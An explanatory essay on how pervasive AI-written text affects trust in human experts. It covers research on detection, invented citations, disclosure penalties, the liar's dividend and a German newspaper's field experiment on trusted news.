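# How pervasive AI-written text affects trust in human experts, and what that means for the oversight of AI

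## What expert testimony is and what AI text changes

Expert testimony is what a person with special knowledge tells others who cannot check it themselves, whether in court, in print, to a government or to the public. Patients rely on it when a doctor reads a scan, and judges rely on it when a toxicologist explains a dose. The oversight of AI also relies on it. Oversight here means that people outside an AI system and the company that makes it can learn what the system does and have it changed or stopped. Few legislators can test a model themselves, so they depend on someone who can. Much of this testimony reaches its audience as text, and readers know that anyone has been able to produce expert-sounding text in seconds since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

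### How a layperson judges an expert

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) gives the question a modern form in *Experts*. He asks whether, when two experts disagree, a novice can have good reason to believe one over the other while remaining a novice. The novice can rarely settle this by following the arguments, because an expert's case rests largely on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which the novice can't verify. The novice must therefore rely on indirect evidence about the experts themselves, and Goldman lists five sources of it.

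The quality of an expert's argument is still some evidence of expertise. A novice can notice that one expert answers every objection while the rival leaves several unanswered. Goldman is more suspicious of speed and smoothness, since a well-coached witness can answer quickly and smoothly without knowing the subject.

Agreement among experts can be stronger evidence, though less often than people suppose. Say that expert X believes a claim H, and that expert Y believes it too. Y's agreement adds to the case for H only if

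P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

A disciple who repeats whatever the master teaches fails this test, because the disciple would agree whether or not the master was right. Even a thousand such disciples therefore add no evidence for the master's claims.

Credentials such as degrees and licences also rely on other experts, who have already assessed the holder. So does peer review, in which specialists assess a paper before a journal publishes it. Some reviewers now use AI for this. People can also judge experts by their interests and biases. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

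Goldman thinks the best evidence may be an expert's track record. Someone ignorant of the field can still check some of the expert's past answers, because answers that once took specialist knowledge to judge can become easy to check with time. For example, in 2000 only a specialist could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there will know on the day.

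*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply to Goldman, questions whether laypeople can reliably reach better justified beliefs by using such cues to judge the people who testify. If they can't, AI text that weakens these cues does less harm than it seems to.

Trust is a reader's willingness to rely on a source, while trustworthiness is how reliable the source is. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the two differ. The researchers had 214 people rate LinkedIn posts without telling them that AI had reworked most of the posts. For some posts, they had told the AI to fit the text to LinkedIn and add an idea that the author had never had. Readers rated these 0.23 points higher for trustworthiness, on a five-point scale, than posts that the AI had only refined. Posts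 fitted to LinkedIn without a new idea scored 0.20 points higher than the refined ones, so readers were probably responding to the style. Still, nobody had checked the invented ideas, and adding them did not reduce readers' trust.

### Which cues AI text weakens

Fluent prose, length, a professional tone and a full list of references used to take training or effort, so readers could use them to judge a writer. A language model now supplies all of them on request. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that complex writing has traditionally been associated with higher peer assessments of a manuscript's scientific merit, but with lower ones among manuscripts written with AI assistance. It warns that editors and reviewers may rely instead on an author's pedigree and institution.

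References should be more reliable, because a reader can look them up. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four large collections. Some references always fail to match any known work because of parsing errors or gaps in the databases, so the study took the failure rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted the excess. It estimated about 147,000 invented references in 2025, projected from trends up to August. These are a small share of the total, between 0.2% and 0.4% of references in three of the collections and 1.9% in SSRN, an archive of working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities. But they are spread thinly across many otherwise ordinary papers, and few checks catch them. When the team followed biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) into journals, 85% of the invented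 references survived into the published version. Reference lists still point mostly to real work, but they are weaker evidence than they were that the author has read any of it.

A correct prediction, such as one of an eclipse, is as good a sign of knowledge as it was before AI text, and so is a record of results that outsiders can check. Knowing who the author is also still gives readers a reason for trust, as a dispute in August 2026 suggests. The billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller had used AI to write an opinion piece for The Wall Street Journal about the Treasury's interventions in the bond market. *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the piece circulated widely in Washington and on Wall Street both before and after the use of AI became known. The Journal's opinion editor defended the piece, arguing that what matters is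 whether the argument is the author's own and whether the author has the standing to make it. Readers were presumably relying on Druckenmiller's career all along.

A publication record is less reliable evidence of expertise. Zhao and colleagues found that before 2023, authors who cited invented references had published much less than comparable authors, but by 2025 they had closed the gap. Agreement among experts could also become weaker evidence. If many experts draft and reason with the same few models, some of their agreement comes from the models, and Goldman's inequality may fail without anyone noticing. This is a conjecture, but it follows directly from the condition.

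### How much text AI now writes

Published estimates run from a few per cent to nearly nine-tenths, largely because they count different things.

The highest concerns scientific papers. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, put the share of open-access biomedical papers with such signs at 89% by December 2025. They did not classify individual papers. They took 379 words that became markedly more common once scientists had language models, fitted the trend in their use from 2018 to 2022, and extended it to predict how many papers would contain them if nobody used AI. Suppose a share β of papers had AI help. Then the share q that contains a given marker word is

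q = (1 − β)h + βa,

where h is the share among unaided papers and a the share among assisted ones. Nobody can observe a, but it cannot exceed 1, so β must be at least (q − h)/(1 − h). The word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025 against a predicted 33%, which gives 0.17/0.67: at least 25% of abstracts had AI help. Groups of marker words, chosen so that nearly every assisted paper contains at least one, give a much tighter bound, and applied to full papers they yield the 89%.

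The method assumes that human vocabulary would have kept following its earlier trends, which becomes harder to believe each year as people pick up the models' word choices or deliberately avoid them. It also counts a paper in which AI polished one paragraph the same as one that AI drafted entirely. In passages of equal length, 68% of discussion sections showed signs of AI use, compared with 32% of methods sections.

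The largest count of AI-written text in news dates from the summer of 2025. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran the commercial detector Pangram on 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers. It flagged 9.1% as partly or wholly AI-generated, and 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000. The rate was higher on opinion pages, where outside experts often write. At The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, the detector flagged 4.5% of opinion articles and 0.7% of news articles. A year later, Albergotti used the same detector on 310 guest columns in these three papers. It labelled 10 as AI-written and another 40 as partly so, or 16% in total, though guest columns are a narrower group than all opinion articles.

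Pangram's maker reports that the detector wrongly flags 0.001% of human-written news, and an outside test found a rate of 0.08%. On a sample of news articles, a second detector, GPTZero, matched 98% of Pangram's "human" labels but only 78% of its "AI" labels. Some of the study's authors work for Pangram's maker, which is the kind of interest Goldman thinks readers should note.

Two recent estimates of how many English-language web pages contain AI text differ by a factor of three. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and estimated that 24% contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 33% among English-only pages but only about 6% on .gov and .edu sites. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) drew on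 the same archive a month earlier and found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages. The figure was 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date.

Both teams used a free version of Pangram. Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English and corrected for errors, while Bestvater and colleagues reported the share that the detector flagged. The simplest correction is

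true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate),

where sensitivity is the proportion of AI texts that the detector catches. In one of the benchmark tests that Visokay and colleagues ran, it caught 72% of fully AI-generated English texts. On pages from before ChatGPT, Pew Research Center, which published the lower estimate, found a false-positive rate of around 1%. With these values 10% becomes about 13%, still far short of 33%. Most of the gap must therefore come from other choices, such as the score at which a page counts as AI-made and the minimum length of text. Until someone reconciles the two, "between a tenth and a third of English-language pages" is about as precise as anyone should be.

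Verdicts on single texts deserve much less confidence than these totals. Visokay and colleagues set their detector to flag 1% of human text in benchmark tests, but among pages from before 2022, almost none of which can have been AI-written, it flagged 4.5% of the English-only ones and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. Even a correct flag doesn't show whose ideas a text contains. Pangram labelled a Washington Post column by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth, entirely AI-written. Schnell told Albergotti that the thinking was his own and that he had used ChatGPT to refine some arguments and check grammar. He also pointed to evidence that detectors are biased against non-native speakers of English.

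### Whether readers can tell

Most readers can barely tell AI-written text from human writing, if at all. The best-known evidence, now dated, comes from six experiments that Jakesch and colleagues published in 2023. About 4,600 participants tried to tell AI-written self-descriptions from human ones in professional, hospitality and dating settings. According to the summary in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), they were right 50% to 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

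Telling AI text from human text has not become easier as models have improved. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants who rated news texts scored human and machine writing almost identically (a difference of 0.04 standard deviations). Professional knowledge helps little. In one study covered by the systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-generated academic texts and 64% of human ones. In another, 45 mental health clinicians could not tell AI-written advice from that of experts.

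Accuracy figures mix two quantities that signal detection theory separates. Discrimination (d′) is how well a person tells one kind of item from another, here AI text from human text. Response bias (c) is a general lean towards one answer whatever the item. In the LinkedIn experiment by Joos and colleagues, participants showed some ability to discriminate, even though their accuracy was only 49%. Three posts in four were AI-altered, so participants' lean towards answering "human" lowered their accuracy. Those who gave a definite answer called 50% of the altered posts AI-made and 25% of the untouched ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.7, compared with 0 for guessing. The experiment used only six original posts.

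Readers' bias toward answering "real" or "fake" can also change direction. In *Can Humans Tell?*, accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts, then declined after about 30 as participants tired and increasingly answered "fake". Readers who tire in this way reject more genuine articles along with the false ones.

People who use language models daily for their own writing, however, identify AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, whereas training raises other people's accuracy only to about 55%.

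### Three ways of losing trust

If readers can rarely tell where a text came from, their trust depends on what they believe about its origin. These beliefs can cause three kinds of harm, which are easy to confuse. A vaccine leaflet written by a doctor can illustrate them.

Readers may trust the leaflet's text less if a label says that AI produced it. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a news article to a representative sample of 3,861 British adults. An AI label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale.

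If readers learn or suspect that the doctor uses AI, they may think less of the doctor. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) found that 261 Japanese participants generally saw authors as less trustworthy and competent after learning of AI's role in a text. The drop was smaller among participants who knew more about AI. The term "disclosure penalty" covers readers' lower opinion of both the text and its author when they are told that AI was used.

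Spillover distrust occurs when the doctor used no AI, but readers trust the leaflet less because they know that AI-made leaflets exist elsewhere. This is possible because AI text is hard to detect, so readers will often suspect the wrong person. Joos and colleagues recount a 2019 experiment on Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. When participants believed that AI had written some of the profiles, they placed less trust in the ones they suspected.

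It is much less clear whether this happens on a large scale. Wang and colleagues also asked respondents how much they worried about misinformation in online news, and the AI label did not significantly raise that worry. However, the question was not about doctors or scientists, and the survey was done in mid-2024, when about half of respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI or were unsure.

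## The view that AI text makes people doubt genuine experts

Philosophers, lawyers and communication researchers have been predicting something like spillover distrust since about 2019. Most were thinking of deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made recordings of people saying or doing things they never said or did, and most wrote before ChatGPT existed. Much of their reasoning also applies to written expertise, and some applies better to text than to video. Between them, they argue that readers who can't tell fabricated experts from genuine ones must discount both, that good writing stops being a sign of knowledge, and that a suspicious public makes it easier to dismiss true reports as fake.

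### Genuine and fabricated experts in one pool

Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry to viewers. Fallis uses the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of information, in which a signal carries information about an event if receiving it changes the event's probability. A video of a politician taking a bribe should make it much more probable that the bribe happened, but it should raise the probability less if such videos often appear when nobody took a bribe. Genuine videos therefore carry less information too, because viewers can't tell them from fakes.

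The same reasoning works for experts. Suppose that genuine experts are right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions. Fabricated ones, such as an invented doctor with an AI-written health column, are right 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss. If readers can't tell them apart, and a share f of messages comes from fabricated experts, then

P(a message is right) = 0.95(1 − f) + 0.5f.

A message is right 90.5% of the time when a tenth of the messages are fabricated, and 72.5% of the time when half are. In the second case, the genuine expert is still right 95% of the time, but a reader who can't tell her messages from the fabricated ones is justified in putting her chance of being right at only 72.5%.

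The loss is steeper when measured as information. For a reader who starts at even odds, one bit would settle the question. A message carries 0.71 bits if every expert is genuine, 0.55 if a tenth are fabricated, and 0.15 if half are. If half are fabricated, the reader would need about three independent messages that all agree to be as sure as they would be after one message from a known genuine expert.

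Readers can also be wrong about f. Suppose they believe that half of the messages are fabricated when only a tenth are. They will then think each message has a 72.5% chance of being right, when the chance is actually 90.5%. A patient with this belief who follows medical advice only when at least 80% sure of it would ignore all of these messages, even though 905 out of every 1,000 are right.

People may well make this kind of mistake. In *A Beacon of Trustworthiness in a Sea of Disinformation*, Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that disinformation makes up between 1% and 6% of the average person's information diet in the United States and Europe. They argue that frequent warnings could make it seem far more common. Readers may also count any text written with AI as a fabrication. Someone who hears that 89% of biomedical papers show signs of AI help could conclude that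 most of biomedicine is suspect, though most of these papers presumably report work that researchers actually did.

Some philosophers think that fakes can undermine knowledge even when they are rare. In the fake barn thought experiment, a driver passes through a county full of convincing barn fronts and happens to look at the one real barn. The driver's belief that it is a barn is true only by luck, so many philosophers deny that it counts as knowledge. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* applies a similar idea to recordings. If a viewer could easily have watched a sophisticated deepfake instead, the viewer's beliefs are unsafe, even though the vast majority of them are true. The paper extends this to testimony, since fraudsters already use AI to imitate people's voices.

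Fakes can undermine warrant, which is roughly what turns a true belief into knowledge. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, separates this harm from two more familiar ones, believing false things and rejecting true ones. Harris grants that the effects on belief are arguably the most significant in practice. That seems right for expert advice, since a patient who follows a good doctor's instructions will benefit whether or not the patient's belief that the doctor is genuine counts as knowledge.

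### When good writing costs nothing

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence described how workers can prove their ability to employers by doing something difficult, provided that it is harder for less able workers. Even a task with no other use can work as a signal, because less able workers don't find it worth the effort.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied whether language models have destroyed a signal of this kind. On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs, and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert compared the market before and after ChatGPT, using 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score all the early proposals and a portion of the later ones, mainly for how closely each was tailored to the job. They then compared a small subset of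 its scores with those of human readers. The site's click data also showed how long applicants took to apply after opening a job post.

Before ChatGPT, applicants who spent longer on their proposals tailored them more and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Tailoring a proposal one standard deviation more improved an applicant's chances as much as lowering the price by $26, in a market where prices ran from $30 to $250. By the spring and summer of 2024, the same difference was worth only about $15, and tailoring no longer predicted a five-star rating. Proposals from the site's own AI tool scored 11.9 out of 18 for tailoring on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. Among the AI-written proposals, those that took longer tended to score lower.

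Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and removed the written proposals from it to isolate the effect of losing the signal. Without the proposals, employers in the model hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures are for a complete loss of the signal, but real employers in 2024 still gave some weight to tailoring.

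The study also contains something close to spillover. The site's AI tool wrote only 14% of the applications after ChatGPT's release, and employers could not see which ones. Yet tailoring lost value across all applications, presumably including those written without AI. Some of the other applicants must have used ChatGPT elsewhere, which the data can't show. An expert who writes a careful report could be in the same position, since readers can no longer tell careful work from an imitation of it.

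There are several reasons not to apply these numbers to experts, however. Before ChatGPT, the average applicant spent about a minute and a half reading the job post and writing the proposal, so a proposal was a much weaker signal than a long technical report. Employers also had little other useful information. A freelancer's country, reputation on the site and speed of applying explained only about 3% of the variation in the ability that proposals signalled, whereas a toxicologist has degrees, publications and former colleagues. Finally, Galdin and Silbert limit their argument to writing meant to persuade. They expect language models to help where writers only want to inform, by making good information easier to produce. Their argument therefore fits an expert witness or an opinion writer better than a doctor writing a leaflet, who mostly wants to inform.

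The study also doesn't show that employers lost trust in freelancers as a whole. In the simulation, the share of jobs that employers filled fell by only 1.5%, and employers ended up about as well off as before, because the workers they hired were less able but charged less. However, employers became worse at telling stronger applicants from weaker ones. If the same happened with experts, the public would still listen to someone, but less often to the right person, and lower prices would do little to make up for bad medical advice.

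### Suspicion and the liar's dividend

People normally believe what others tell them. The communication researcher Timothy Levine proposed in his 2014 truth-default theory that they do so without considering whether each statement is true. This usually serves them well, because most communication is honest and checking everything would take too long. They abandon this default when something makes them suspicious. In Dobber and colleagues' account of the theory, the triggers include a motive to deceive, a dishonest manner, an incoherent message, a conflict with known facts, and a warning from a third party.

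The last of these matters most here because it doesn't require any fault in the message. A news story about AI-written medical advice could make a reader suspicious of an accurate leaflet. In Levine's theory the suspicion is temporary. Michael Hameleers, a communication researcher at the University of Amsterdam, suggested in 2023 that constant attention to misinformation could instead push people into a "deception default", in which they expect to be misled. There is little evidence for an effect that strong. In his experiment, participants who had received warnings rated the credibility of true information at 3.95 on a seven-point scale. Dobber and colleagues, including Hameleers, point out that this is close to the midpoint and looks more like uncertainty than disbelief.

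Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, explains how suspicion could also make testimony less reliable. People who testify imply that they are sincere and know what they are talking about, and they risk their reputations if either is untrue. Recordings add to this pressure. They sometimes correct false testimony directly, as when a tape from June 1972 proved that Richard Nixon had lied about the Watergate cover-up. More often they deter it, because people who know that a recording may exist have a reason to be careful. Rini calls this an epistemic backstop. She worries less about people believing deepfakes than about them distrusting all recordings by reflex after a few public disputes over whether a recording is real. Speakers would then have less reason to be honest, and listeners would have less reason to believe them.

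Written reports never had the authority of recordings, so they have less authority for AI text to undermine. Rini's argument applies to experts mainly when they support their words with photographs, scans or recorded observations.

The law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) point out in *Deep Fakes* that once people know convincing fakes exist, someone caught in a genuine recording can call it a fake and hope to be believed. They call this advantage the liar's dividend, and note that it grows "in proportion to success in educating the public about the dangers of deep fakes". Warning people about fakes would therefore also help liars dismiss genuine evidence.

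Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested this in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants saw a real news item, as video or text, in which one of four former politicians made an offensive or embarrassing remark. In four of the experiments, they then saw either no response from the politician or a claim, written by the researchers, that the story was misinformation. Some of these claims played on the difficulty of knowing what is true, while others attacked the politician's opponents.

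Both kinds of claim worked against text. Across the four experiments, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations, and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44% of those who read the story with no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial. Even supporters of the other party became less opposed to the politician. The appeal to uncertainty failed both times against video. The attack on opponents failed against video in 2021 but raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022, just after the midterm elections.

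The evidence that participants came to believe the lie is weaker. In three experiments, belief in the scandal did not change significantly. The fifth used a more precise question, whether the politician "really said" the words, and belief fell from 44% to about 35%.

The difference between text and video is bad for experts, because their findings mostly reach the public as text. A chemical company facing a damaging toxicology report could try the same denial, with no recording to contradict it. But the experiments didn't test denials of technical findings, and part of the difference may come from the wording, since the politician in the video condition had to allege that someone had made a deepfake, which is a bolder claim than saying a written story is untrue.

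### Objections and replies

Readers can check where a message comes from, whereas the mixing calculation treats all messages as one pool. Suppose that half of all messages come from fabricated experts, and that checking the source lets a reader discard nine-tenths of these and keep every genuine one. Only one in eleven of the remaining messages is then fabricated, and the share of messages that are right rises from 72.5% to 91%. Even a rough identity check therefore recovers most of the lost accuracy.

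Defenders of the view can accept this and reply that it mainly helps experts who are already well known. In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Rini warned that without reliable recordings, people would have only the messenger's reputation to rely on. That would help a famous hospital, but not an unknown junior researcher who has found a fault in a widely used drug. Impostors can also use a trusted name, as the voice fraudsters do. The objection shows that genuine experts need not all lose credibility together, but those without a reputation could still lose a good deal of it.

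The calculation also assumes that fabricated experts are right no more than half the time. If AI-written columns by invented doctors were right 90% of the time, a pool with equal numbers of real and invented doctors would be right 92.5% of the time, and readers would lose little by trusting it. Such accuracy becomes more plausible as models improve. But better models help less when someone invents an expert to sell a product or spread a lie, because that person chooses the conclusion first, and a more capable model only makes the argument for it more persuasive.

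Readers who face a mix of genuine and fabricated experts also may not discount them all equally. Research cited in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* found that people did no better than chance at telling deepfake videos from real ones, but overestimated their ability. If readers of text are similarly overconfident, they will accept some fabricated experts and reject some genuine ones. The genuine experts they reject would fare worse than the calculation suggests, while the rest would lose nothing.

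The evidence on lost signals is also disputed. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) also finds that AI has made cover letters on Freelancer less informative, but it found no evidence of a change in overall matching rates or wages. This is only partly reassuring, because the hiring rate also barely changed in Galdin and Silbert's simulation even as the ablest workers lost out, although wages there fell by 5%. *Signaling in the Age of AI* notes that the harm could be greater in markets where employers have fewer credible alternatives to the cover letter. Experts usually offer credible signals besides their prose. Goldman was wary of smooth delivery long before language models, and readers who once mistook good prose for knowledge may do better without that signal, provided they turn to something more reliable.

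The liar's dividend may depend little on AI. In their third experiment, Schiff and colleagues compared a politician's claim of misinformation with an apology and with a plain denial. The claim won 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology, but not significantly more than the plain denial, which politicians have always used. The researchers reply that plain denials may work better now that people expect fakes, though their design could not test this. In another experiment, a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim removed the small gain in support.

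Claims of misinformation did not reduce trust in the media compared with no response, which fits poorly with the idea of spillover. A single claim may be too little to change such a general attitude, and trust was already low, with between 23% and 33% of participants in the comparison groups trusting the media. Dobber and colleagues, by contrast, found lower trust in journalism after alarming articles about generative AI.

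Rini raises another objection herself. People have known for decades that photographs can be doctored, and Photoshop made it easy, yet they still largely trust one another's testimony. She replies, in part, that recordings feel more like reality than still pictures do, so losing faith in them would be more disturbing. This reply doesn't help the case about text, because text has always been easy to fake and has never felt like seeing something for oneself.

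She also replies that someone who doubts a recording can ask for a second one from a different angle, which an honest witness may be able to supply, but deepfake technology lets a liar supply it too. Readers test experts in much the same way, by asking for references, raising objections and seeing whether the answers hold up. An impostor with a language model can now produce plausible answers in seconds, which makes one of the few direct tests open to a novice much easier to pass.

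## The view that trusted sources gain when fakes spread

Readers who trust every source a little less still need news and advice. If fakes damage most sources more than the good ones, readers may come to depend on the good ones more than before. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) make this argument about newspapers in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* and test it with a field experiment in Germany. They accept that fakes lower trust in genuine sources, but argue that those sources need not lose their audience as a result. Filipe Campante, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, said in an interview excerpted in beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes* that if trustworthiness "becomes really scarce, then it becomes very valuable".

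### How demand can rise while trust falls

In the researchers' model, every outlet's reports scatter around the truth, and the variance of that scatter is the outlet's noise. Readers want accurate reports, so the noisier an outlet is, the less they want it. AI fakes add Δ to an ordinary outlet's noise. A trustworthy outlet keeps some of the fakes out, so its noise rises by only αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1.

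Suppose a newspaper starts with a noise of 1 and a social media feed with a noise of 3. If Δ is 2 and the newspaper's α is 0.25, the newspaper's noise rises to 1.5 and the feed's to 5. The newspaper is now less accurate, so readers are right to trust it less. But its advantage over the feed also grows, from 2 to 3.5.

The result depends on the newspaper's defences. If it has none, α is 1, and noise rises to 3 for the newspaper and 5 for the feed. The feed is then only 1.7 times as noisy as the newspaper, down from three times, so readers have less reason to prefer the newspaper. Campante and colleagues conclude that such a uniform shock lowers demand for good outlets.

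A simple rule shows how strong the defences must be. A reader who combines two independent sources as accurately as possible gives each a weight proportional to 1/noise. The newspaper's weight then changes as follows:

| Case | Newspaper's noise | Feed's noise | Weight on the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI fakes | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| α = 0.25 | 1.5 | 5 | 77% |
| α = 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 71% |
| α = 1 | 3 | 5 | 62.5% |

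Under this rule, the newspaper gains only if α is smaller than its original noise divided by the feed's, which here is one-third. Keeping out half of the new noise isn't enough, because the newspaper had so little noise to begin with that even a modest addition is relatively large. A different rule for how readers choose would give a different threshold, but Campante and colleagues also limit their prediction to sufficiently trustworthy outlets.

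The model also explains why surveys of trust can mislead. Surveys usually measure trust in each source separately, but relying on a source means choosing it over others. A patient may trust the family doctor slightly less than last year and still phone the surgery more often, because health websites have become much worse. A survey would record the fall in trust but not the greater reliance.

In an extended version of the model, outlets decide how much to spend on keeping fakes out. They generally spend more as fakes spread, because a trustworthy outlet can then charge more and still sell more. *Generative AI and deceptive news consumption* (Sandrini and Somogyi, 2023) reaches a gloomier result with a model in which people can read the news through an AI portal instead of visiting the outlet. Early improvements in AI hurt news outlets and help deceptive ones. Later improvements benefit readers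 but still not the outlets that produce the news, so a source can become more useful to the public and earn less from it.

### The experiment at Süddeutsche Zeitung

Süddeutsche Zeitung is Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper, with about 285,000 online subscribers in 2024. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, it invited subscribers by email and 1% of website visitors by pop-up to take a short picture quiz. One of the researchers, Felix Hagemeister, works there as a data scientist, and the newspaper had a commercial interest in the result.

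The fullest account is in slides that Campante and colleagues presented in July 2026. The team randomly split the quiz's 17,199 takers into two groups. One group saw three pairs of pictures and had to say whether AI had made the left one, the right one, both or neither. They were right 28% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. The control group saw similar pairs of real photographs and had to say which countries they were taken in. They were right 88% of the time. Both quizzes took about four minutes.

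The AI quiz raised readers' concern about disinformation by about 0.3 standard deviations. It also lowered trust in all six outlets and platforms in the survey, which ranged from the public broadcasters to TikTok and included Süddeutsche Zeitung itself. The fall in trust is 0.1 standard deviations in the 2025 abstract and 0.05 in the 2026 slides, probably because the two figures measure different things. The detailed results in the slides imply a fall of 0.04 to 0.07 for each outlet separately and about 0.09 for an index that averages all six, so 0.05 is the better figure for trust in a single source. Trust in Süddeutsche Zeitung fell by 0.019 points on a scale from 0 to 3, which is equivalent to about one reader in fifty moving down one point.

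The team could also see the activity of about 6,000 participants on the paper's website. In the three days after the quiz, those who had tried to spot the AI pictures visited 2.5% more often than the control group, or one extra visit every nine days. Price (2025), in *AI increases misinformation–and the value of trusted news*, written for a publishers' trade body, describes this effect as lasting more than two weeks. That is generous, because the average over the first 14 days is still positive but includes the strong first days, and from the sixth day onwards the difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

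The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. Five months later, the share of readers who still subscribed was about 1.2 percentage points higher in the AI group (the 2025 abstract gives 1.1). Roughly 2.9% of that group had cancelled, compared with 4.1% of the control group, a reduction of nearly a third. Campante and colleagues estimate that this is worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper, but in the experiment the difference was only about 36 people. Oddly, the gap kept widening for months after the extra visits had faded. Perhaps the quiz changed how some subscribers thought about the newspaper when a renewal came up, but the data can't show this.

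The quiz slightly lowered readers' stated trust and, on average, didn't change what they said they would pay for a subscription, but it made them a little less likely to cancel. Someone who saw only the survey answers would have concluded that the quiz hurt the newspaper.

The slides contain some evidence against the simpler explanations that the AI quiz was more fun or that failing it made people curious. The extra reading was mainly political and economic news, with no increase for sports, and participants didn't click on more articles about AI. In the control group, people who found their quiz hard visited no more often afterwards than people who found it easy. Still, a visit is weak evidence of reliance, because someone may open a newspaper more often to check a rumour while believing less of what it prints.

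In February 2026 the team did a follow-up survey of a different sample of 1,683 people and found no lasting effect of the quiz on concern about disinformation. The estimate was −0.02 standard deviations, a difference easily explained by chance. Trust in the paper hadn't changed either, but this survey could hardly have detected a fall, since almost everyone gave Süddeutsche Zeitung the highest possible score.

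### Which readers the result covers

The participants were far from typical. Of the 17,199, 94% already subscribed to the newspaper, and the control group's trust in it averaged 2.91 out of 3. The experiment therefore shows how people behave when they already pay for a source they trust, but provides little evidence about how people find such a source.

The measured gain in visits came from the heaviest readers. Roughly the top quarter, who averaged more than 11 visits a day, added about 0.25 visits a day. The lightest quarter, who visited about once every three days, showed no measurable increase. Light readers may still have responded in the same proportion without the experiment detecting it, since a 2.5% rise for them would be less than 0.01 visits a day and the margin of error was about 0.07.

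The effect was also stronger among readers who found the AI quiz hard. They visited more often and cancelled less, while those who found it easier showed no clear change. A plausible explanation is that people turn to a trusted source when they realise they can't spot fakes themselves. But the team did not assign difficulty at random, and it had written in its registration of the trial, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante and colleagues, 2025), that such differences could go either way.

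The quiz used pictures, which limits what it can show about expert text. A newspaper can defend itself against fake pictures by sending photographers or buying from agencies that do. It has fewer defences against text, because a contributor can write a column with AI and not say so. In 2026, the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung printed a guest opinion piece by a state premier and learned only afterwards that the premier had used AI for it, the German broadcaster DW reported. Using AI doesn't make a column wrong, but a paper that can't tell how its contributors write will find it harder to keep out wrong ones, so its α for opinion pieces may be closer to 1 than its α for photographs.

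### What other experiments found

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment with readers' real behaviour. The closest thing to a replication is a second trial by the same group, registered as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (Campante and colleagues, 2025). In September 2025 they divided about 150,000 people on Süddeutsche Zeitung's mailing list into three groups. One group was emailed a link to an article and quiz on spotting deepfake videos, another was emailed a link to an ordinary article, and the third received no email. This design separates the effect of the topic from the effect of receiving any email, and with about 50,000 people in each group, the trial could measure retention much more precisely than the first experiment. The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results. Even a clearly positive result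 would come from the same newspaper's subscribers.

Experiments with broader samples have had mixed results. Thorson (2024), in *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust*, found the most favourable result for established sources, though her studies were not about AI. In 2019 she showed some of 3,507 American adults headlines about misinformation, such as one on Facebook's plans to check photographs. Those who saw them trusted the media more than those who didn't. In a second experiment, drawing attention to such coverage raised trust in print news and lowered trust in news on social media. Thorson's explanation is that journalists mostly blame social media for misinformation, which reminds readers that newspapers check their facts.

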